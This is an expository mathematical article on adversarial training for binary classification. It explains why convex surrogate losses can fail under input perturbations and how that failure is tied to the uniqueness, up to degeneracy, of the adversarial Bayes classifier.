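# Uniqueness of the adversarial Bayes classifier and the consistency of convex losses

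## Why can a convex loss fail when inputs may be perturbed?

Binary classification is the task of giving each input one of two labels, such as "stop sign" or "not a stop sign". Neural networks do this well on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can often flip a network's answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. One of the most popular defences is adversarial training, in which the learning algorithm searches for the worst small change to each training input and fits the classifier to the changed inputs. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, still start from the formulation that Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed some years ago, which seeks the classifier with the lowest average worst-case loss.

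Nobody knows how to minimise a classifier's number of mistakes efficiently, so practitioners minimise a convex function instead, called a *surrogate loss*, and trust that a low loss means few mistakes. In ordinary classification, this trust is justified under conditions that statisticians know exactly. But when an adversary can perturb the inputs, the loss can reach its lowest possible value while the classifier gets every input wrong under attack. For data with a density, Frank (2025) proved in *Adversarial consistency and the uniqueness of the adversarial bayes classifier* that convex losses can be trusted exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique, in a sense that needs careful definition.

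### Classifiers and their errors

Inputs are points x in d-dimensional space. For any region E, the measure P0 gives the share of all data that lies in E and has label −1, and the measure P1 gives the share that lies in E and has label +1. Their sum, P = P0 + P1, has total mass 1.

A classifier is a set A. It predicts +1 on A and −1 on the complement Aᶜ. Its *classification risk* is the share of data it gets wrong:

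R(A) = ∫ 1_{Aᶜ} dP1 + ∫ 1_A dP0

Here 1_A is the indicator of A (1 on A and 0 elsewhere), so the first term counts the +1 points outside A and the second counts the −1 points inside. Learning algorithms usually produce a real-valued function f instead of a set. Thresholding f at zero gives the classifier A = {x : f(x) > 0}, and R(f) means the risk of that set. An output of exactly 0 therefore counts as a prediction of −1.

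Let η(x) be the probability that a point at x has label +1. The best possible classifier predicts +1 where η(x) is above 1/2 and −1 where it is below. Where η(x) equals 1/2, either label is wrong half the time, so the choice doesn't matter. Any set of points labeled +1 under this rule is a *Bayes classifier*, and its risk is the average of min(η, 1 − η) over the data. The best label at x depends only on η(x), so the rule can be applied to each point separately.

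Now let an adversary move each input by a distance of at most ε. The adversary knows the classifier and the true label. For any function g, write

S_ε(g)(x) = sup of g(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

for the largest value of g within reach of x. The *adversarial classification risk*, or robust error, is then

R^ε(A) = ∫ S_ε(1_{Aᶜ}) dP1 + ∫ S_ε(1_A) dP0

which is the share of data that the adversary can get the classifier to mislabel. A +1 point counts as an error as soon as any part of Aᶜ lies within ε of it, even if the point itself sits comfortably inside A.

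Suppose half the data has label −1 and is spread evenly between −1 and 0, while the other half has label +1 and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The classifier A = (0, ∞) makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, so R(A) = 0. But if ε = 0.1, the adversary can push every point within 0.1 of 0 across the boundary. These points make up 10% of the data, 5% on each side, so R^ε(A) = 0.1.

A set that minimises R^ε is an *adversarial Bayes classifier*. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) proved in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* that at least one exists for every distribution. The point-by-point rule can no longer be used to find one, because the label at x affects every data point within ε of x.

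### Why anyone minimises a surrogate

Gradient descent cannot minimise classification error directly, because the indicator function that counts errors has zero derivative wherever its derivative exists. Minimising the error on a finite dataset is a combinatorial problem, which is intractable for most interesting families of classifiers. The standard solution, described in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), is to replace the indicator with a convex function φ of the *margin* α, which is f(x) for a +1 point and −f(x) for a −1 point. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and larger the further f(x) is from zero on the correct side. Familiar choices of φ are the hinge loss max(1 − α, 0), the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−α)) and the exponential loss e^(−α). If f is linear in its parameters, the average loss is convex in them too, and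 convex optimisation can find the global minimum. Neural networks are trained with the same losses, but without that guarantee of finding the global minimum.

Throughout, φ is continuous and non-increasing, and it tends to 0 as the margin grows. The surrogate risk is the average loss,

R_φ(f) = ∫ φ(f) dP1 + ∫ φ(−f) dP0

and the *adversarial surrogate risk* is the average of the worst loss within distance ε of each input:

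R_φ^ε(f) = ∫ S_ε(φ(f)) dP1 + ∫ S_ε(φ(−f)) dP0

Adversarial training reduces this last quantity. The question of *consistency* is whether doing so also reduces R^ε. Consistency is defined using sequences because an algorithm produces a series of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and because there may be no best function. For example, if every label is +1 and φ is the exponential loss, the surrogate risk approaches 0 as f grows, but no finite f attains it. A *minimising sequence* of a risk is a sequence of functions whose risk tends to the lowest possible value.

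A loss φ is consistent for a distribution if every minimising sequence of R_φ is also a minimising sequence of R. It is *adversarially consistent* for a distribution if every minimising sequence of R_φ^ε is also a minimising sequence of R^ε. In either case, the loss is inconsistent if even one sequence drives the surrogate risk to its minimum without driving the error to its own minimum.

### The ordinary case, and what convexity forces

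Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved that, without an adversary, a convex loss φ is consistent for all distributions exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and its slope there is negative. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition.

To see why, look at a single point. If the label is +1 with probability η and the function takes the value α there, the expected loss is the *conditional risk*

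C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α)

and its lowest value over all α is C_φ*(η). For the hinge loss this minimum works out as 2 min(η, 1 − η), and for the exponential loss as 2√(η(1 − η)). The surrogate risk R_φ(f) is just the average of C_φ(η(x), f(x)) over the data, so minimising it means minimising the conditional risk separately at each x. Consistency then comes down to whether a near-minimal α must have the right sign.

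The derivative of C_φ(η, α) in α at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative when η > 1/2 and φ′(0) < 0. Because C_φ(η, α) is convex in α, its value at every α ≤ 0 is then at least φ(0), which is strictly more than the minimum. A sequence that approaches the minimum therefore cannot keep predicting −1 at such a point. When η < 1/2, the same argument with signs reversed shows that it cannot keep predicting +1.

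A convex loss can fail without the differentiability condition. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, which is convex and decreasing with a kink at 0. At a point where η = 0.4, the conditional risk has slope −0.4·2 + 0.6·1 = −0.2 just to the left of 0 and −0.4·1 + 0.6·2 = 0.8 just to the right, so its minimum is at α = 0. The values α = 1/n approach 0 from above, so their surrogate risk approaches the minimum. But they all predict +1, which is wrong 60% of the time, while predicting −1 would be wrong only 40% of the time. The loss fails because the minimum is at zero, which is arbitrarily close to values of α that give either prediction.

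Every convex loss has a minimum at zero for one value of η, namely 1/2. The proof takes two lines:

C_φ*(1/2) ≤ C_φ(1/2, 0) = φ(0), by trying α = 0;

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(½α − ½α) = φ(0) for every α, by convexity.

Hence C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0), so an output of zero minimizes the expected convex loss when both labels are equally likely. This is harmless in ordinary classification, because either sign gives the same expected classification error at such a point. It becomes harmful when the adversary can choose between neighbouring points whose outputs are all close to zero but differ in sign.

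### A ball of evenly mixed data

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) uses this weakness to prove that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions. Its counterexample places both labels at a single point. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) sets the same example on a ball, which gives the data a density and shows that point masses do not cause the failure.

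Let both classes be uniform on the same closed ball of radius ε around the origin, each with mass 1/2. The input carries no information about the label, so η = 1/2 everywhere in the ball. Define

f_n(x) = 1/n for x ≠ 0, and f_n(0) = −1/n.

Start with the surrogate risk. Every point of the ball lies within ε of the centre. For a +1 point the adversary's best move is therefore to the centre, where the margin is −1/n and the loss is φ(−1/n). For a −1 point the adversary wants f_n to be positive, which it is everywhere else; the margin is again −1/n and the loss again φ(−1/n). So

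R_φ^ε(f_n) = ½φ(−1/n) + ½φ(−1/n) = φ(−1/n) → φ(0)

because φ is continuous. No function can do better than φ(0). The worst loss near x is at least the loss at x itself, so R_φ^ε(f) ≥ R_φ(f), and R_φ(f) is at least C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0). The functions f_n form a minimising sequence.

The adversary, however, can move every +1 point to the centre, where f_n predicts −1, and every −1 point off the centre, where it predicts +1. Every point is then misclassified, so the robust error R^ε(f_n) is 1 for all n. Predicting the same label everywhere gives a robust error of 1/2, which is the minimum because even the ordinary risk cannot be lower than 1/2 on this data.

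| n | Hinge loss (minimum 1) | Logistic loss (minimum 0.6931) | Robust error (minimum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7444 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.6982 | 1 |
| 1000 | 1.001 | 0.6936 | 1 |

Someone watching only the loss would conclude that training had all but finished.

Better-behaved functions can fail in the same way, without the exceptional value at a single central point that no real training run would produce. With Euclidean distance, one example is f_n(x) = x₁/n, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x. This linear function gets flatter as n grows. Every +1 point has x₁ ≤ ε, so the adversary can bring its first coordinate down to 0 or below. Nearly every −1 point has x₁ > −ε, so the adversary can raise its first coordinate above 0, and the exceptions have zero volume. The robust error is therefore 1 again. The worst loss anywhere is at most φ(−2ε/n), which also tends to φ(0).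 The functions fail because the adversary can change the sign of their outputs, which are so small that the change barely affects the loss.

The constant functions 1/n also minimise the surrogate risk in the limit, but their robust error is 1/2, the best possible. The constant function 0, which attains the surrogate minimum exactly and predicts −1 everywhere, has the same robust error. Frank and Niles-Weed conclude from this last case that checking whether exact minimisers of the surrogate (allowing infinite values) also minimise the error, which is enough in ordinary classification, is not enough with an adversary. An exact minimiser can have the lowest possible robust error while sequences approaching it do not, so a proof of consistency has to deal with the sequences themselves.

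The function 0 also shows why the convention for an output of zero matters. Some earlier work on adversarial losses counted that output as a mistake for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that convex losses then fail because of the convention rather than the adversary. Suppose there is no adversary and both labels occur at a single point with equal probability. The function 0 minimises any convex loss, but the strict convention gives it an error of 1 when 1/2 is possible. No convex loss would then be consistent even in the ordinary setting, contrary to the classical theorem. Reading zero as −1 removes this problem, and the counterexample on the ball still holds because f_n never takes the value 0.

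### Which losses always work

The argument on the ball used only one fact about φ, that C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0). Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this is the only obstruction. A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when

C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0).

On the ball, the strict inequality prevents a minimising sequence from continuing to change sign within reach of every point. If f takes both signs within reach of a point, the worst loss there is at least φ(0) for either label. If this happens throughout the ball, the surrogate risk is at least φ(0). A well-chosen constant function has a risk arbitrarily close to C_φ*(1/2), which is now lower than φ(0) by a fixed amount that does not shrink as n grows. For general distributions, Frank and Niles-Weed show that the inequality holds exactly when every α that minimises C_φ(η, α) is at least some fixed distance from 0, with the same distance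 for all η. This excludes the region near zero where the bad sequences take their values.

Convexity forces equality, so no convex loss meets the condition. Some non-convex losses do, among them the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid.

This is a worst-case result, since a loss is inconsistent if it fails on even one distribution. In the distribution used here, the two classes are identical and all the data fits in a ball no wider than the distance the adversary can move a point. Frank calls it "fairly atypical", which seems fair, because the inputs carry no information about the labels. Meunier and colleagues proved that if the lowest possible robust error is zero, every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent. That covers two classes that lie more than 2ε apart. Most data worth classifying falls between these cases, with classes that differ but overlap,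 or that come closer together than 2ε. These two results don't determine for which of those distributions minimising a convex loss still minimises the robust error.

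## When do two optimal robust classifiers count as the same?

Frank proved that, for data with a density, the consistency of convex losses depends on whether the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique. Strict uniqueness would almost never hold. If no data lies within ε of a point, the label of that point doesn't affect the error, so changing it gives a different classifier that is also optimal. A useful definition of uniqueness has to ignore such differences but count those that an adversary could exploit.

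### Existence without a formula

Write A^ε for the set of points that lie within ε of some point of A. The robust error is then

R^ε(A) = P0(A^ε) + P1((Aᶜ)^ε)

The two terms are the shares of data with label −1 and with label +1 that the classifier loses to attack.

It takes a proof to show that some set attains the lowest possible sum. A sequence of sets with ever lower robust error might break up into finer and finer stripes and approach no set at all. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, get around this by letting the sequence converge to a function u with values between 0 and 1, a kind of fractional classifier. They extend the robust error to such functions so that the error of u is the average error of the sets {x : u(x) ≥ t} over thresholds t between 0 and 1. The error of u is no higher than the lowest error of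 any set, and none of these sets can do better than that, so almost every threshold gives an optimal set. (The full proof takes some care with sets of measure zero.)

Their adversary can move a point by any distance strictly less than ε. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri) proves that an optimal classifier also exists when the adversary can use the full distance ε, under the most common ways of measuring distance, including the Euclidean one. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) treats the problem as a zero-sum game between the adversary and the classifier, and proves that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating. The classifier's strategy in that pair is an optimal set.

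None of these proofs gives a formula for the optimal set, and Awasthi and colleagues stress that, unlike the ordinary Bayes classifier, it cannot be found point by point. The optimal label at a point can even differ from the label of all nearby data. In an example below, every data point near 0 has label −1, yet predicting +1 there is optimal.

### Combining two optimal sets

If the sets A1 and A2 are both optimal, so are their union and intersection.

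To see this, count how often a fixed point x belongs to the expanded sets. It lies within ε of A1 ∪ A2 exactly when it lies within ε of A1 or of A2. If it lies within ε of A1 ∩ A2, then it lies within ε of both. The converse fails, since x may be close to one point of A1 and a different point of A2 while the two sets have nothing in common. Hence

1_{(A1∪A2)^ε} + 1_{(A1∩A2)^ε} ≤ 1_{A1^ε} + 1_{A2^ε}

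at every x. The same inequality holds for the complements, because the complement of a union is the intersection of the complements and vice versa. Averaging the first inequality over P0 and the second over P1, then adding, gives

R^ε(A1 ∪ A2) + R^ε(A1 ∩ A2) ≤ R^ε(A1) + R^ε(A2)

The right side is twice the minimum. Neither term on the left can be below the minimum, so both equal it. Bungert and colleagues use this property, called submodularity, to show that there is a smallest and a largest optimal set, apart from differences of measure zero.

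The smallest and largest optimal sets can differ greatly. Bungert and colleagues place four data points at the corners of a square with sides of length 2ε, and give opposite corners the same label. Their adversary can move each point anywhere inside an open disc of radius ε around it, and the four discs don't overlap. Any set that contains the two +1 discs and avoids the two −1 discs has a robust error of zero. The smallest such set is the pair of +1 discs, and the largest is the whole plane without the −1 discs. They take this as evidence that we can't expect uniqueness of any type. But all these sets agree everywhere the adversary can move a data point, so it's reasonable to look for a definition under which they count as the same.

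### Why equality almost everywhere is the wrong test

In ordinary classification, two classifiers count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero, and the Bayes classifier is unique if any two optimal classifiers are the same in this sense. When the data has a density, changing the label a classifier assigns to a single point never changes its ordinary error, so such a change can be ignored.

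Changing a classifier's prediction at a single point can raise its robust error. In the introduction's example of two touching intervals, with label −1 to the left of 0 and +1 to the right, the classifier (0, ∞) has a robust error of 0.1 at ε = 0.1. If we remove the point 0.5 from the set, the classifier predicts −1 there. The ordinary error is still 0, but the adversary can now move every +1 point between 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5. Those points make up another 10% of the data, so the robust error doubles to 0.2. If we also remove 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the adversary can move every +1 point to a place where the classifier predicts −1, and the robust error is 0.55, even though this classifier differs from (0, ∞) at only five points.

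One possible fix is to forbid the adversary from using sets of measure zero. Bungert and colleagues show that the choice of measure then matters a great deal. Suppose there are two data points, one at −1 with label −1 and one at 1 with label +1, and let ε = 1.5. An unrestricted adversary can move either point to 0. Any label at 0 is wrong for one of them, so the robust error is at least 1/2. But if the adversary has to ignore every set that contains no data, it can gain only by moving one data point onto the other. They are 2 apart, which is too far, so the error drops to 0. The labels of empty regions therefore matter when an adversary can reach those regions from the data.

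### Equivalence up to degeneracy

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, takes a different approach, which is to check whether two optimal sets can be mixed safely. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A1 and A2 are *equivalent up to degeneracy* if every measurable set E with

A1 ∩ A2 ⊂ E ⊂ A1 ∪ A2

is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. Such an E keeps the label of every point on which A1 and A2 agree, and labels the other points in any way at all. The adversarial Bayes classifier is *unique up to degeneracy* if any two of them are equivalent in this sense.

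The evenly mixed data on the ball does not satisfy this definition. Predicting −1 everywhere and predicting +1 everywhere are both optimal there. The sets on which these classifiers predict +1 are the empty set and the whole space, so every set lies between them, including the one on which the counterexample's functions f_n predict +1. But the classifier given by the sign of f_n is not optimal.

A set D is *degenerate* for an adversarial Bayes classifier A if every measurable set E with A∖D ⊂ E ⊂ A ∪ D is also optimal, so the points of D can be labeled in any combination. As the ball example shows, D may fail to be degenerate even if switching all of it from −1 to +1 at once preserves optimality. Two optimal sets are equivalent exactly when the set where they disagree is degenerate for either of them.

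Because unions and intersections of optimal sets are optimal, checking uniqueness only requires looking at pairs in which one set contains the other. For data with a density and ε > 0, Frank proved that this notion is an equivalence relation in the usual mathematical sense, so the optimal sets fall into separate classes. (This can fail when the data sits on single points.)

The edge of an optimal set is always degenerate for such data. In the example with two touching intervals, replacing (0, ∞) with [0, ∞) lets the adversary exploit only one more −1 point, −0.1, and a single point has no mass. Removing 0.5 was harmful because it let the adversary move previously safe data to a point with the wrong label.

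### An interval whose labels do not matter

Degenerate sets can also contain a good deal of data. In an example from Frank, the −1 data has density p0 = 1/5 for |x| ≤ 1/4, and the +1 data has density p1 = 3/5 for 1/4 < |x| ≤ 1. Class −1 is thus a middle block with mass 1/10, and class +1 surrounds it with mass 9/10. Without an adversary, predicting −1 on the block and +1 elsewhere gives zero error.

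Predicting +1 on the whole line misclassifies all the −1 data and nothing else, so its robust error is 1/10 for every ε. Frank compares this classifier with the other candidates to show that it is optimal once ε is at least 1/8. A pairing argument gives the same result. It matches each −1 point x between 0 and 1/4 with the +1 point x + 1/4, and each −1 point x between −1/4 and 0 with the +1 point x − 1/4. There is more than enough +1 data for every −1 point to have its own partner. The midpoint of each pair is 1/8 from both points, so the adversary can move both there when ε is at least 1/8. Any label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of them, so its robust error is at least the mass of the −1 data, which is 1/10.

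Now let ε be between 1/8 and 1/4, and remove from the line any subset S of the interval

D = [−1/4 + ε, 1/4 − ε]

The classifier now predicts −1 on S. Everything within ε of S lies in the block, so no +1 point becomes vulnerable, except possibly at the block's two ends, which have no mass. The robust error is therefore at most 1/10, the mass of the −1 data, and the pairing argument shows that it cannot be lower. S could be all of D, a single point or the rational numbers in D. The interval D is degenerate, and there are infinitely many optimal sets.

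These sets don't all have the same ordinary error. The whole line gets every −1 point wrong, for an error of 1/10. Removing all of D corrects the −1 data inside it, which has a mass of

(1/5) · 2(1/4 − ε) = (1 − 4ε)/10

and leaves an ordinary error of 2ε/5. No optimal set can do better, because predicting −1 any closer to the surrounding +1 data would expose some of it.

| ε | Interval D | Ordinary error, whole line | Ordinary error, D removed | Robust error of both |
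|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | [−0.125, 0.125] | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | [−0.10, 0.10] | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | [−0.05, 0.05] | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | the point 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The paper gives the gap as 2(1 − 4ε)/5, which is four times too large. At ε = 1/8 that would be 1/5, twice the mass of the −1 class. The corrected figure still supports Frank's observation that choosing carefully among the optimal robust classifiers can recover some ordinary accuracy without losing robustness, though in this example the gain is at most 5 percentage points. Equivalent classifiers are therefore interchangeable only in their robust error. They would not count as equal almost everywhere, since they differ on a region that contains data.

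When ε is below 1/8, the labels predicted on D affect the robust error again. At ε = 0.1, predicting −1 on D = [−0.15, 0.15] keeps the −1 points within 0.05 of the centre correctly classified under every allowed perturbation. This lowers the robust error to 0.08, compared with 0.10 for predicting +1 on the whole line.

### A test using one class

Checking the definition directly means checking every possible mixture of every pair of optimal sets. Frank gives a simpler criterion. If the data has a density and ε > 0, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when

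P0(A^ε) is the same for all adversarial Bayes classifiers A.

In words, every optimal classifier must lose the same share of class −1 to attack. The two terms of the robust error add up to the same minimum for all of them, so comparing P1((Aᶜ)^ε) works just as well. (A further equivalent condition, that some optimal attack leaves no tied mass, is the one that connects uniqueness to convex losses.)

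Uniqueness fails when two optimal classifiers differ in the share lost from class −1. In the example with two touching intervals and ε = 0.1, the classifier (−0.1, ∞) loses the −1 data between −0.2 and 0 but no +1 data, while (0.1, ∞) loses the +1 data between 0 and 0.2 but no −1 data. Both have a robust error of 0.1, which is the minimum because an adversary can move each −1 point x in [−0.2, 0] and the +1 point x + 0.2 to their midpoint, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. The share lost from class −1 is 0.1 for the first classifier and 0 for the second, so uniqueness fails even though the classes don't overlap and the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique.

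The example with the block passes the test when ε is at least 1/8. The +1 data is three times as dense as the −1 data, so a classifier that gets some −1 points right under attack must get three times as much +1 mass wrong. Every optimal set therefore misclassifies the whole −1 class under attack, so P0(A^ε) is always 1/10 and all the optimal sets belong to a single equivalence class.

### Why the test works

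One direction follows from closure under unions and intersections. Suppose every optimal set loses the same share of class −1, and take any two optimal sets, A1 and A2. Their intersection and union are also optimal, so they lose the same share of class −1 and hence the same share of class +1. Any set E between the intersection and the union loses at least as much of class −1 as the intersection and at most as much as the union. These amounts are equal, so E loses the same amount. The same reasoning applies to class +1, so E is optimal.

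For the other direction, suppose A1 and A2 are equivalent, with A1 inside A2. Let U be the interior of A2∖A1. Split U into the points whose coordinates are all rational and the points with at least one irrational coordinate. Both subsets are dense in U, so if ε is positive, an adversary who can reach U from some data point can reach both subsets from it.

Let E consist of A1 together with the rational points of U. A −1 point within reach of U is also within reach of a rational point, so E loses as much of class −1 as A1 ∪ U does. A +1 point within reach of U is also within reach of an irrational point, where E predicts −1, so E loses as much of class +1 as A1 does. Therefore

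R^ε(E) − R^ε(A1) = P0((A1 ∪ U)^ε) − P0(A1^ε)

Because A1 and A2 are equivalent, E is optimal and the left side is zero. Adding U to A1 therefore doesn't increase the loss on class −1. The rest of the region between A1 and A2 lies on the edges of the two sets, and since the data has a density, edges of optimal sets don't affect the losses. So A1 and A2 have the same loss on class −1. For two equivalent sets that aren't nested, comparing each with their union gives the same conclusion. Frank's proof uses the same two dense subsets, but applies them to the optimal attack.

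The problem appears on the two touching intervals if we add only the rational numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 to (0.1, ∞). Under attack, the new set misclassifies all the −1 data that (−0.1, ∞) misclassifies and all the +1 data that (0.1, ∞) misclassifies. Its robust error is therefore 0.2, although it lies between two sets that each have a robust error of 0.1.

The same argument limits how thick a degenerate set can be. Suppose D contained the ball of radius ε around each point in some positive share of the −1 data. Labelling D as +1 would misclassify that data, while labelling D as −1 would classify it correctly under every perturbation. But equivalent classifiers must have the same adversarial error on class −1. The same goes for class +1, so almost no data point can have its whole ε-ball inside a degenerate set. In the example with the block, the interval D extends 1/4 − ε on either side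 of 0, which is at most ε exactly when ε is at least 1/8.

### What changes at ε = 0

The dense subsets are interchangeable only because the adversary can move points. At ε = 0, the set A^ε is just A, and the rational points of a region contain none of its data while the irrational points contain all of it. The definition and the test are then no longer equivalent.

Without an adversary (ε = 0), any two Bayes classifiers disagree only where the labels are tied, apart from a set with no mass, so they can be mixed freely. Under the definition, every Bayes classifier would therefore be unique up to degeneracy. The test is stricter because it requires P0(A) to be the same for all Bayes classifiers. Frank notes that this requirement is the usual notion of uniqueness and that it holds only when points with η = 1/2 have probability zero.

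The ball of evenly mixed data can also be kept at a fixed size while ε varies. At ε = 0, every set is a Bayes classifier, and all of them are equivalent under the definition. For any positive ε, predicting −1 everywhere and predicting +1 everywhere are still optimal, but they are no longer equivalent, because labelling the rational points +1 and the rest −1 gives a robust error of 1.

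## Why does uniqueness make convex losses consistent?

The exact statement of Frank's theorem is as follows. Suppose that P0 + P1 is absolutely continuous (it has a density), and that φ is consistent in the ordinary sense and satisfies C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0). Then

φ is adversarially consistent for P0 and P1 if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The hinge, logistic and exponential losses meet both conditions on φ, as does every convex loss with a negative derivative at 0. The uniqueness condition depends only on the data, ε and how we measure distance, not on φ. For any distribution with a density, these losses are therefore either all consistent or all inconsistent, so if the hinge loss is inconsistent, switching to the logistic loss won't help.

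The printed theorem omits the assumption that φ is consistent in the ordinary sense. Both halves of the proof use this assumption, and the theorem is false without it. A counterexample uses the loss with a kink from the introduction and data spread over a ball, where every point has label +1 with probability 0.4. Predicting −1 everywhere is optimal, with a robust error of 0.4, and the test below shows that this classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The conditional risk of this loss has its minimum at 0 when η = 0.4, so the constant functions 1/n minimise the adversarial surrogate risk in the limit. But these functions predict +1 everywhere, so their robust error is 0.6.

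The rest of this section proves that uniqueness is sufficient. (The converse needs a separate construction of a bad sequence.)

### Attacks as distributions

With an adversary, we can no longer choose the best output at each point separately. The proof therefore fixes the attack first. This leaves an ordinary classification problem on the data the adversary has moved, and the point-by-point reasoning works again.

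An attack turns P0 into some other measure P0′ and P1 into P1′. We need a way to express that no point has moved further than ε. A *coupling* of two measures Q and Q′ is a measure γ on pairs (x, x′) that records how much mass went from x to x′. Its first marginal is Q and its second is Q′. The *Wasserstein-∞ distance* is

W∞(Q, Q′) = inf over couplings γ of ess sup ‖x − x′‖

where the essential supremum is the largest distance that any mass travels, ignoring pairs with no mass. Other Wasserstein distances average the distance travelled, so they stay small if a little of the data moves a long way. W∞ does not. Some coupling always attains the infimum, so W∞(Q, Q′) ≤ ε exactly when one can turn Q into Q′ by moving every point by at most ε. The mass at a point may also split and go to several places.

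### Every attack gives a lower bound

If x′ lies within ε of x, then S_ε(g)(x) ≥ g(x′), because the left side is the largest value in the ball. Averaging this over a coupling gives

∫ S_ε(g) dQ ≥ ∫ g dQ′ whenever W∞(Q, Q′) ≤ ε.

Now take any classifier A and any attack within the budget. Write P′ = P0′ + P1′, and let η′ be the probability of label +1 at a point of the attacked data. Then

R^ε(A) ≥ P1′(Aᶜ) + P0′(A) ≥ ∫ min(η′, 1 − η′) dP′

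The last quantity is the lowest ordinary error that any classifier can achieve on the attacked data. Call it R̄(P0′, P1′). The pairing arguments in the previous section were bounds of this kind, since they moved points with opposite labels to a common midpoint. The same steps work for the surrogate:

R_φ^ε(f) ≥ ∫ C_φ(η′, f) dP′ ≥ ∫ C_φ*(η′) dP′

and we can call the last integral R̄_φ(P0′, P1′).

The minimax theorems say that the best of these lower bounds is exact:

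min over A of R^ε(A) = max of R̄(P0′, P1′)

inf over f of R_φ^ε(f) = max of R̄_φ(P0′, P1′)

Both maxima are taken over all attacks with W∞(P0, P0′) ≤ ε and W∞(P1, P1′) ≤ ε, and each is attained by some attack. Pydi and Jog proved the first theorem for data with a density. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves the second for a very general class of losses.

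The second theorem implies the first, even for data without a density. Frank and Niles-Weed show this in their later paper on consistency with the ρ-margin loss, which equals 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin ρ, and stays there. For this loss C_φ*(η) = min(η, 1 − η), so R̄_φ and R̄ are the same function. The loss is also never smaller than the indicator of an error, so R^ε(f) ≤ R_φ^ε(f). If f minimises the surrogate risk and (P0*, P1*) is the best attack on it, then

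R̄(P0*, P1*) ≤ R^ε(f) ≤ R_φ^ε(f) = R̄_φ(P0*, P1*) = R̄(P0*, P1*)

Both ends are the same number, so f also minimises the robust error and the attack also maximises R̄.

In the earlier example with a block of −1 data, such a bound is enough to prove that a classifier is optimal. The −1 data has density 1/5 for |x| ≤ 1/4, and the surrounding +1 data has density 3/5 up to |x| = 1. Let ε = 1/8. The adversary moves every −1 point outwards by 1/8 and every +1 point with |x| ≤ 1/2 inwards by 1/8, and leaves the rest in place. Both groups land on the region 1/8 ≤ |x| ≤ 3/8, the −1 data with density 1/5 and the +1 data with density 3/5. The probability of label +1 is now 3/4 in that region and 1 wherever else there is data. Since +1 is always the more likely label, the lowest possible error on the attacked data is the total mass of the −1 data, 1/10. Predicting +1 everywhere also has a robust error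 of 1/10, so the classifier and the attack are both optimal, and we don't need to compare any other candidates.

### When a classifier and an attack are both optimal

Let A be any adversarial Bayes classifier and (P0*, P1*) any attack that maximises R̄. Write P* = P0* + P1*, and let η* be the probability of label +1 under this attack. The two ends of the chain of inequalities for R^ε(A) are now equal, so every step in between is an equality too. This gives two conditions:

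1. P1((Aᶜ)^ε) = P1*(Aᶜ) and P0(A^ε) = P0*(A).
2. A contains almost all attacked data with η* > 1/2 and almost none with η* < 1/2.

The first condition means the attack causes every error an adversary could force on A. The second means A is an ordinary Bayes classifier for the attacked data. In optimisation, these are called *complementary slackness* conditions. Conversely, any classifier and permitted attack that satisfy both conditions are optimal.

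They lead directly to a test for uniqueness. The previous section showed that for data with a density and ε > 0, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when P0(A^ε) is the same for every optimal A. By the first condition, P0(A^ε) equals P0*(A). By the second, this number satisfies

P0*(η* > 1/2) ≤ P0(A^ε) ≤ P0*(η* ≥ 1/2)

The two bounds differ by P0*(η* = 1/2). Both classes have equal mass where η* = 1/2, so the difference is half of the *tied mass* P*(η* = 1/2). If the tied mass is zero, P0(A^ε) can take only one value and the classifier is unique.

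This covers the example with the kinked loss. Leaving the data unchanged is optimal for the adversary there, so η* is 0.4 everywhere and there are no ties. The block example has no ties either, since η* is either 3/4 or 1.

### Extending η* to the whole space

To prove that uniqueness implies zero tied mass, we need optimal classifiers that reach the two bounds. The sets where η* > 1/2 and where η* ≥ 1/2 are not enough to define them, because η* is meaningful only where attacked data lands and a classifier has to label every point. In the block example, no attacked data lands between |x| = 3/8 and |x| = 1/2, yet predicting −1 there would expose a good deal of +1 data to attack.

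Frank and Niles-Weed's theory supplies a function η̂, defined on the whole space, together with an attack (P0*, P1*), such that:

- η̂ = η* at almost every attacked point;
- the attack moves almost every +1 point x to a point x′ where η̂ takes its smallest value within ε of x;
- the attack moves almost every −1 point x to a point x′ where η̂ takes its largest value within ε of x.

In other words, the adversary moves each point to where its true label is least likely. The statement in Frank's posted paper swaps the two classes, pairing the smallest value with class −1 and the largest with class +1. Her proofs use the correct pairing, which is the one given here. Under the swapped pairing, the adversary would move points to where the classifier is most likely to get them right.

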